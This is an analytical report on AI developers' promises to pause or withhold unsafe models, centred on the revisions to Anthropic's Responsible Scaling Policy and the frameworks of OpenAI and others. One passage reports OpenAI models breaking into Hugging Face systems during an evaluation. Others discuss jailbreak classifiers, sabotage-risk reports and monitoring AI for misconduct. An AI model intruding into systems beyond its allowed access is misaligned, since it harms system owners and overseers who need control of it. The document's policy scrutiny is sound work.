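# Promises by AI Developers to Withhold Unsafe Models, and Their Effect on What Developers Disclose

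## What does a developer promise when it promises to withhold a model?

A pause commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will stop or delay training or deploying a model if stated safeguards are not in place. Since September 2023, most large American developers and several elsewhere have made one, usually in a longer document on severe risks called a safety framework. The promises began as voluntary, and the company that makes one usually also runs the tests, reads the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The promises share a vocabulary but differ more than it suggests. Whether a promise can bind a company, and whether it makes the company more or less open about danger, depends first on what the company has promised.

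### Thresholds and safeguards

A developer tests for dangerous capabilities because nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. The model acquires its abilities in training, without engineers programming each one. The training that makes it useful to a vaccine researcher may also make it useful to someone who wants to start an epidemic. Companies therefore run evaluations, which test what a model can do when skilled people try hard to bring out a dangerous ability.

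A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk. Some limit what users can get out of a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring accounts. Others protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Filters and refusals do little without that protection, because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training.

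An if-then commitment ties a capability threshold to safeguards: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment, development or both until they are. Holden Karnofsky described this form in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He had helped develop the idea a year earlier, and he credited the term to earlier work.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting such advice, and may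 store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. Building a model one may not store makes little sense, so Karnofsky expected a developer to pause further development once it saw signs that the threshold was near.

Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed the threshold, because that would mean giving novices a laboratory and waiting to see who makes a weapon. Karnofsky describes three substitutes. Volunteers can do comparable laboratory work on a harmless stand-in, though this is slow and expensive. A human expert can play the part of a future model over a chat channel, so that testers learn where in the process advice matters most. Testers can also ask the model biology and chemistry questions, which was the most common method in 2024. Answering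 questions is easier than making a weapon, so failing is stronger evidence than passing. A model that fails is probably no substitute for an expert, provided the testers got the best out of it, but one that passes may be dangerous or may have memorised similar questions. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, adding safeguards when tests suggest that the threshold is close rather than waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

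### The things a developer can withhold

"Withhold" can mean at least five different things. A developer can stop or slow training, so that the more capable model does not yet exist. It can finish a model but not deploy it internally, so that its own staff and automated systems cannot use it. It can use the model in-house but not offer it to customers. It can sell access through its own servers but not publish the weights. Or it can release the model with one function disabled, for instance by blocking its answers on a dangerous subject.

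Which of these acts helps depends on which safeguard is missing. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and was then called ARC Evals, explains this for the bioweapon case. If the developer cannot stop users, including its own employees, from getting help with a weapon, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights, keeping the model off the market does not solve the problem, because the weights can be stolen before release. The developer must secure them as well as it can and stop developing further models with the same capability until its security is adequate.

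Company policies also differ in whether they set conditions for halting deployment, development or both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Six had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere had neither. A company with both may still set different risk thresholds for each. OpenAI's first framework, as Karnofsky described it, barred deployment of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, but let the company go on developing one that scored "high". OpenAI could therefore keep its promise about release while continuing to train a "high" risk model.

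A model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), the pre-release model involved was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so no promise about release could have covered the break-in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the following month, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. It also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Pausing training is a separate decision from withholding a product.

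Publishing a model's weights needs its own promise. A developer can tighten the filters on a model it serves from its own machines, but it cannot recall published weights or stop users from removing the safeguards. A capability that is acceptable behind filters may therefore be unacceptable in an open model. Karnofsky thought there was a case for a rule against open release past the weapons threshold, but he did not settle the question, because some risks might justify better security for a closed model without justifying the loss of an open model's benefits.

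### Where the idea came from

METR published its proposal on 26 September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", with "scaling" meaning any growth in capability, including growth from better tools and prompting. METR wanted each policy to state which test results would make it unsafe to continue, which protections the developer needed, and how the developer would catch warning signs early. It also wanted to know whether the developer was prepared to pause if dangerous capabilities arrived and protections could not catch up quickly. The last component was accountability, which covered how outsiders could check that the developer was keeping to its policy and how to prevent rushed or opaque changes to it.

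The proposal was meant to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. Those who expected dangerous models soon could expect a halt soon, while the rest could expect developers to do little more than run tests. Some readers worried that METR was offering company policies in place of regulation, and in October 2023 it edited the post to say that voluntary commitments would not be enough and were not intended to replace regulation. It also softened its claim about what adopting such a policy would show. In the original wording, which survives in ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*, a policy should be a reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" the point of danger and react appropriately. In the edited version, it should "ideally" be a signal of how likely the developer is to do so.

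Anthropic published the first such policy a week before METR's post. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the most notable part of the policy, which it replaced in February 2026. OpenAI adopted a framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind had one by mid-2024.

Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The UK government's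 *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gave prominence to this promise, the strongest in the text.

Read literally, this promise is broader than much of what followed, because it covers development as well as deployment. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI all signed it, but a year and a half later METR found no condition for halting development in any of their frameworks. The commitments are also weaker than the headline promise suggests. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Each must report publicly on how it carries the commitments out, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead, but it lets signatories change their approach if they publish their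 reasons. In a reaction the UK government published with the announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said that regulation would have to accompany it.

Karnofsky took much the same view of voluntary promises in his Carnegie paper later that year. He called the work "experimenting and prototyping", and did not expect such promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run. He sketched a timetable of one or two years of voluntary policies, followed by industry standards and outside audits, and then regulation built on whatever had proved practical. In the meantime, a company that kept its promise might be overtaken by a competitor that had not made one.

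### The escape clause

METR had anticipated that careful developers might slow down while careless ones moved as fast as they could, and that the result could be more dangerous than having no policies. It therefore suggested that developers' policies include a way out, now usually called an escape clause.

METR allows this exit only if the developer believes that the risks from other actors' continued scaling are unacceptably high and has exhausted the other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. Even then, the developer may continue scaling only "in some scenarios", which METR did not specify. While it does, it must keep working with states or other authorities for immediate limits on all developers, including itself.

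A developer that invokes the clause must explicitly tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is doing so and that its scaling is no longer safe. It must make clear that AI systems, including its own, pose catastrophic risks now, rather than hypothetical risks later. It must also be accountable for the decision to proceed, and continue rigorous testing and work on protections throughout. METR expected companies to prioritise protections partly to avoid ever having to make such an announcement.

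Under this wording, no outside body has a say in whether the conditions hold, and METR did not include customers or the public among those who must be told. Still, the exit would be hard to use, because executives would have to tell a government plainly that their company is endangering people and intends to continue.

The version in Karnofsky's Carnegie paper is much less demanding. The developer may stop adhering to its commitments once an actor that hasn't made such commitments is close to building more capable models. This trigger depends on the rival's position in the race, whereas METR's depended on the danger that the rival's scaling posed. The sample wording also includes no duty to declare anything, although Karnofsky pointed readers to METR for more detailed language. He hoped the situation was not imminent, since the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading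 models had shown interest in if-then commitments.

Karnofsky later criticised METR's wording as well. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, so he has a stake in the matter, but the problem he described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is real. The clause assumed that tests would reveal a moment at which risk became unacceptable. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months and one well-resourced randomised trial later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer in this position would struggle to use METR's exit. It must add safeguards or pause because it cannot show that the model is safe, but it cannot truthfully announce an immediate catastrophic risk because it does not know that there is one. Karnofsky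 would now tone down the language about immediate danger but keep the exit, since he holds that these policies were never meant to work by getting responsible developers to slow down unilaterally.

### What the promises are for

That last claim is open to dispute. The 2023 case for these policies included stopping dangerous models. METR wrote that if the evaluations were accurate, one should expect development to halt wherever dangerous capabilities appeared. *RSPs are pauses done right* presented the policies to campaigners for an AI pause as the concrete proposal their movement lacked. However, Karnofsky, who said he was describing his own thinking and not METR's, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal".

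His first aim had been to get safeguards built in time. A company that has publicly tied a certain protection to safe development will work hard to have it ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. METR's post made this argument too, saying that a policy commits a developer to succeed at its protective measures if it wants to keep scaling. Some early evidence for the effect comes from Anthropic's own, fairly specific account, quoted in Karnofsky's Carnegie paper. Anthropic said that its security, trust and safety, and other teams had greatly stepped up hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next level of its safeguards on schedule.

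A promise to withhold a model prevents a dangerous release only if the company accepts the consequences of withholding it when the time comes. Karnofsky argued that a promise can get safeguards built without being ironclad. Managers do need to believe they would lose something by missing the standard, and they have less reason to hurry if everyone expects the company to waive the delay.

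## What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and logged the changes each time, so its promise is unusually easy to track. The first four versions contained a commitment to pause. Anthropic removed it from the fifth, in February 2026, and did not restore it in the next four.

### The terms of 2023

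In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. It placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised not to train such a model until it could make the weights hard for criminals to steal and expensive even for states to steal. It also promised not to deploy one until world-class experts had spent many dozens of hours trying and failing to get seriously dangerous help from it.

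The pause commitment followed from these requirements. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them. It called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and warned that complying with higher levels might require technical breakthroughs. Readers in 2023 therefore had reason to think any pause could be long.

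Anthropic also described how a pause would begin. It would test a model whenever the model's effective compute (a measure of scale that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give early warning, ideally with a sixfold margin before real danger. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, training would stop while staff checked for a false alarm. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights immediately and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

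The board could amend all of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and the company would publish any change before applying it. Anthropic expected most changes to be small, but it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in a "situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, it would consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

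Ordinary competition did not count as this kind of emergency. In a footnote on how it would assign safety levels, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the background risk, so a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. The stated purpose was to avoid a "race to the bottom". In its submission to the British government, Anthropic described the policy as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting".

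### A wider exit

The promise was still prominent a year later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

But the clause on rivals had changed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Version 2.0 of the policy no longer required an extreme emergency before Anthropic could relax its safeguards. Anthropic might do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. METR had wanted developers to exhaust other remedies before using such a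 clause, but Anthropic's clause, which appeared in a footnote, did not require this.

Version 2.0 also followed Anthropic's first admissions that it had not met the exact terms of its policy. Anthropic reported on its page of policy updates that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the numerical margin with informal estimates. Its reasons were plausible, since rushed tests are worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin with confidence. Still, Anthropic had responded to missing its own terms partly by easing them, and it could do so without outside approval.

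In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic also dropped its original promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update added thresholds beyond ASL-3, for help to state weapons programmes and for dramatic acceleration of AI research. But Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, as Williams and Freund note, so nobody could say in advance exactly what the company would have to achieve to avoid a pause.

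### The safeguards of May 2025

The promise came closest to taking effect in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not pause.

The most visible new protection was a set of classifiers, smaller models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers, and block material that could help with such weapons. Anthropic also built a system for exempting trusted users, offered bounties to people who found ways past the classifiers, and monitored for new attacks. To protect the weights, it introduced measures including limits on how much data could leave its systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy a very large file.

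In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he believes Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) without a policy much like the one it had. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. The rest of the work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get the companies that resell Anthropic's models to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. A public goal, with a senior officer responsible for it, gave them a reason to cooperate.

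Karnofsky is an insider who worked on the safeguards, but he remains unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and has long criticised Anthropic, doubts that the effort achieved much. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimated that basically any model could be jailbroken with about ten hours of work, a small part of the time anyone would need to build a biological weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. The two men disagree about how much protection the safeguards provide, but even if Habryka's estimate is correct, Karnofsky may still be right that the promise got them built.

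The security half of ASL-3 is a less clear success. Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to protect its model weights against. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explained that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on every question than from theft, which few employees could carry out anyway.

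That reasoning may be right, but the timing makes it look as if Anthropic adjusted the standard to fit the security it had. Karnofsky describes real confusion inside Anthropic about what the standard required. Some people thought the weights should be safe even from technically sophisticated employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others never thought the standard covered such employees, and he thinks the company would probably have met their version even without the new limits on outgoing data. Anthropic amended the text to adopt this easier reading, which was not very ambitious, and called the change a minor revision.

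The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains more generally in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic changed requirements "somewhat when inconvenient", and the May 2025 amendment fits that description. A promise to delay can push a company to build protections, but the deadline also gives it a motive to reinterpret the requirement. Outsiders could at least see the change because Anthropic logged it.

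### What version 3.0 removed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It also dropped the tiered safety levels, keeping their names only for protections already in place.

As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strong safeguards under its old policy and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts the strong ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The old commitments were therefore also conditional in principle, but Anthropic needed a reason to proceed without the strong safeguards, whereas it now needs a reason to wait for them.

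The new policy replaces the old policy's single list with two. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, including keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. The second, which is much more demanding, contains what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For example, a developer whose models could stand in for the rare experts needed to create a novel weapon should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal those models. Anthropic uses the second list to guide its own planning and lobbying but says it cannot commit to following it alone.

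Anthropic now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap to push staff to meet deadlines. The roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic (2026) calls "ambitious, yet achievable" and says are not hard commitments. They include central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of misconduct, and new research into protecting model weights. The company says it will grade itself in public and try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. On 2 April 2026, it reported meeting two goals, both modest. It had launched the security research projects, for which it then set more detailed targets, and had finished an internal report on data retention.

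Karnofsky admits it is an open question whether a roadmap will motivate people as much as the threat of a halt. He thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews can provide much of the same motivation, and he expects people to try harder for a target they can reach, as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. This is reasonable for achievable goals, but less so when the necessary protection is out of reach, because a roadmap of achievable goals will tend to omit that protection.

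The last new element is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the danger from its models and explain its reasons for proceeding. Karnofsky hopes these assessments will also be more honest, since staff felt pressure under the old policy to find that a model had not crossed a threshold.

One change that attracted less attention was the removal of a threshold for AI research ability. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only the higher one, for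 models that would dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the new policy dropped the duty to show that the company had brought the risk down to an acceptable level.

The rewrite did not change existing protections. Williams and Freund, who were at first wary of the change, stress that Anthropic weakened only what it had promised to do later.

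### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, set out in an appendix on competitors. The wording below comes from version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026.

In the first case, Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

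The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay its own highly capable models until it can do so. If only one rival has introduced a better protection, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily to delay its models.

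Neither situation covers the race that Anthropic says it fears, in which a careless competitor is close behind or ahead. The first promise does not apply when such a competitor is close, nor the second when even one company at the frontier is careless. Neither promise applies without clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing in private, and Anthropic concedes that it often will not have enough information and will have to use its judgement.

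The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that the second test would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, Karnofsky's original example, would not by itself trigger either promise to delay.

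After version 3.0, Anthropic added a sentence about pausing. In version 3.4, it says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even in cases that the appendix does not cover. The idea first appeared in version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, and the company's log describes it as a clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it always was. A written promise to strongly consider pausing is useful because employees can point to it, but it doesn't restore the old commitment.

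The other revisions mostly concern oversight. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. Neither the Trust nor a reviewer gained the power to order a pause. Williams and Freund also point out that the new policy leaves unclear what Anthropic would do if it could not meet even its own unconditional list.

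### The three reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

The first is the grey zone, where the evidence does not settle whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic had expected to recognise clearly when a model crossed one of its thresholds. It would then add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too. Instead, its models began passing most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

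This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that a pause would alarm anyone. Karnofsky thinks that stopping in the grey zone, where a model may or may not be dangerous, would look like crying wolf and would encourage competitors, whose fundraising and recruiting would probably improve. The uncertainty is a weaker reason to give up the commitment. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold or else act as though it might be above. That rule works in the grey zone, and Anthropic followed it in May 2025. The company may end up stopping for a model that was harmless all along, but the part of the plan that failed was persuading others.

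The second reason is political. Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Regulation was supposed to spread the burden, which a careful company would otherwise bear alone. Anthropic argues in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

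Karnofsky says that the weak prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026 and did not prompt the revision. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but argue that if only strong regulation can solve it, Anthropic should lobby for regulation harder than it does. Some of Karnofsky's readers made the same complaint more heatedly. One, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, and not to treat political will as something beyond anyone's control.

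The third reason is that one company cannot meet the higher requirements on its own. Anthropic's example is SL5, the highest security level for model weights in a ranking by RAND, an American research institute. SL5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. RAND calls it "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from the national security community.

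The example is accurate but leaves out SL4, the level between ASL-3 and SL5, which would protect weights from theft by states. Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the old policy's ASL-4 security standard, which was due next. Anthropic now recommends roughly this level for the most capable models across the industry. For SL4, the argument rests on Karnofsky's judgement, not RAND's. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be the same.

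He may well be right about the engineering. But the 2023 commitment was written for the case where models improve faster than the company can protect them, and Anthropic had said at the time that compliance might need breakthroughs. The difficulty was therefore foreseen, and it did not make the promise meaningless. Keeping the promise was about to require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic had come to think that keeping it would do more harm than good.

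Karnofsky also explains why Anthropic did not wait and use its escape clause. Staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, one achievable and one not. He also expected that invoking the clause would cause no public alarm and would teach other companies that they could drop such commitments once they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund also object that a company needing to invoke an exit for small additional risks has a strong incentive to argue that its additional risk is small.

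### Was it a broken promise?

Critics charge that Anthropic let people rely on a promise much firmer than the one it was prepared to keep. Nobody in the dispute claims that the company lacked the right to amend its policy. The first version provided for amendments, the board approved this one, and the company published it with reasons. The critics also don't point to any model that Anthropic released in violation of the pause commitment while it was in force.

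Habryka bases this on what employees told him. On more than a dozen occasions, he writes, people at Anthropic said the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. These conversations arose because he thought Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities. Employees disputed that, and told him the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. Others said they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. Habryka told them this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. He says nearly all of them dismissed the objection.

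Most of those conversations were private, but one exchange is public. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the policy's sentence about pausing. He called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". He also cited Anthropic's commitment to define, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt scaling beyond that level. Anthropic gave up that commitment in March 2025.

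After the rewrite, Hubinger defended his earlier statement, saying he had claimed that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He agreed that people should now expect less from such policies, because their value had depended on governments turning them into regulation. His distinction is logically sound, but the critic had wanted to know when Anthropic would pause, and no one can tell that from lines the company can move as it approaches them. Habryka replied that what turned out to matter was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. By April 2026, a prediction market that Habryka had opened on the question stood at about zero.

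In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he denies that loosening a commitment is dishonourable in itself. He says he always saw the policy as a first draft, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one had he known how rigidly people would read it. He adds that a voluntary pause was never a main aim.

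Habryka and others agree that Karnofsky has been consistent about this, but his aims do not determine what Anthropic promised. He was not working at Anthropic when it adopted its policy. In 2023 the company used the words "commit to pause" and "unilaterally adopting", and said it would loosen the policy in a major way only in an extreme emergency. This wording did not make the commitment depend on what ordinary competitors do, and Anthropic added that condition in a footnote a year later.

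Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose posts Mowshowitz reproduces, prefers the new policy. But he thinks that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He includes himself among those at fault. He defends Hubinger's comment, which he thinks people have quoted out of context.

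The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked Thomas when Anthropic had decided that the commitments were not firm. Thomas replied that there was no single moment, but that staff had widely seen early discussion of something like the new approach by January 2025. Karnofsky says he began campaigning for it in February 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), published that May, still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the change only shortly before its release, but for about a year people outside Anthropic had been reading a commitment that the person responsible for revising it wanted to remove.

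Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that the company was not making "any kind of U-turn". That is hard to reconcile with the texts. Anthropic followed its own terms for amendment, but it broke its promise to pause, in the ordinary sense of the word. It withdrew the promise before it could burden the company much, and after some of its staff had used it to answer critics.

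Anthropic may still have been right to drop its promise to pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely. They came to accept it partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a commitment the company would not follow. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he would like the company to stop scaling for other reasons. But he thinks people who break promises should answer for it even when they had good reasons.

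Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He is glad that Anthropic admitted the change in advance, which he thinks shows more integrity than quietly breaking the commitment later. But he would no longer call anything in the policy a "commitment", only an "intention". He argues that public anger was the only penalty for breaking the old promise, so Anthropic cannot fairly cite it as a reason to make fewer promises. He expects the company to take some care but release its models anyway. If it ever takes a long pause that significantly harms the company, he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong, and has asked his readers to remind him.

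## What have other developers promised, and have they kept to it?

Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's old policy was the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies and wants outsiders to set the standards. Some other companies have been slow to publish a framework at all. Twenty promised to publish one, at the Seoul summit or afterwards, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight signatories had not produced one. One signatory, Zhipu.ai, is Chinese, but METR's list includes no Chinese company.

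### Four frameworks

The table gives the halting terms of four large developers as of December 2025, when METR compared them. The numerical limit for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes from Gallagher.

| Developer | Dangers covered | What triggers a halt | Can halt release | Can halt development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" capability without adequate safeguards (release); "Critical" capability before OpenAI has specified safeguards for it (development) | Yes | Yes |
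| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | A "critical capability level" reached before protections are ready | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | "Critical" risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | A score past a set limit, such as lying more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK | Yes | No |

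The companies measure danger against different baselines, so a rival's release could weaken some of their promises more than others. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice more than the tools available in 2021 would. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. A rival's dangerous release changes neither measurement. Meta asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If "uniquely" means that no other available tool would work as well, a competitor's careless release could bring Meta's later models under the threshold, and Meta would not need an escape clause to release them.

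xAI has the most exact limit of the four, but it commits itself only loosely. It describes its framework as outlining thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR also found no commitment in it to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, and no timetable for tests. Seven of the twelve companies had made that commitment, and nine had said when they would test.

### OpenAI's terms

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of the three fields the company tracks. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model becomes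 Critical, the company must stop developing it, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Presumably OpenAI must also put them in place, because the framework elsewhere requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Read alone, though, this clause would let development resume as soon as OpenAI had written the standard down. OpenAI had no Critical standard in April 2025, so it was promising to stop until it met a standard that it would set for itself later.

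OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive can reject them or decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or his designate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board itself can reverse it. Amendments to the framework go through the same process, and no outsider votes on them. OpenAI (2023) called its first framework "a living document", and it used the same phrase for version 2.

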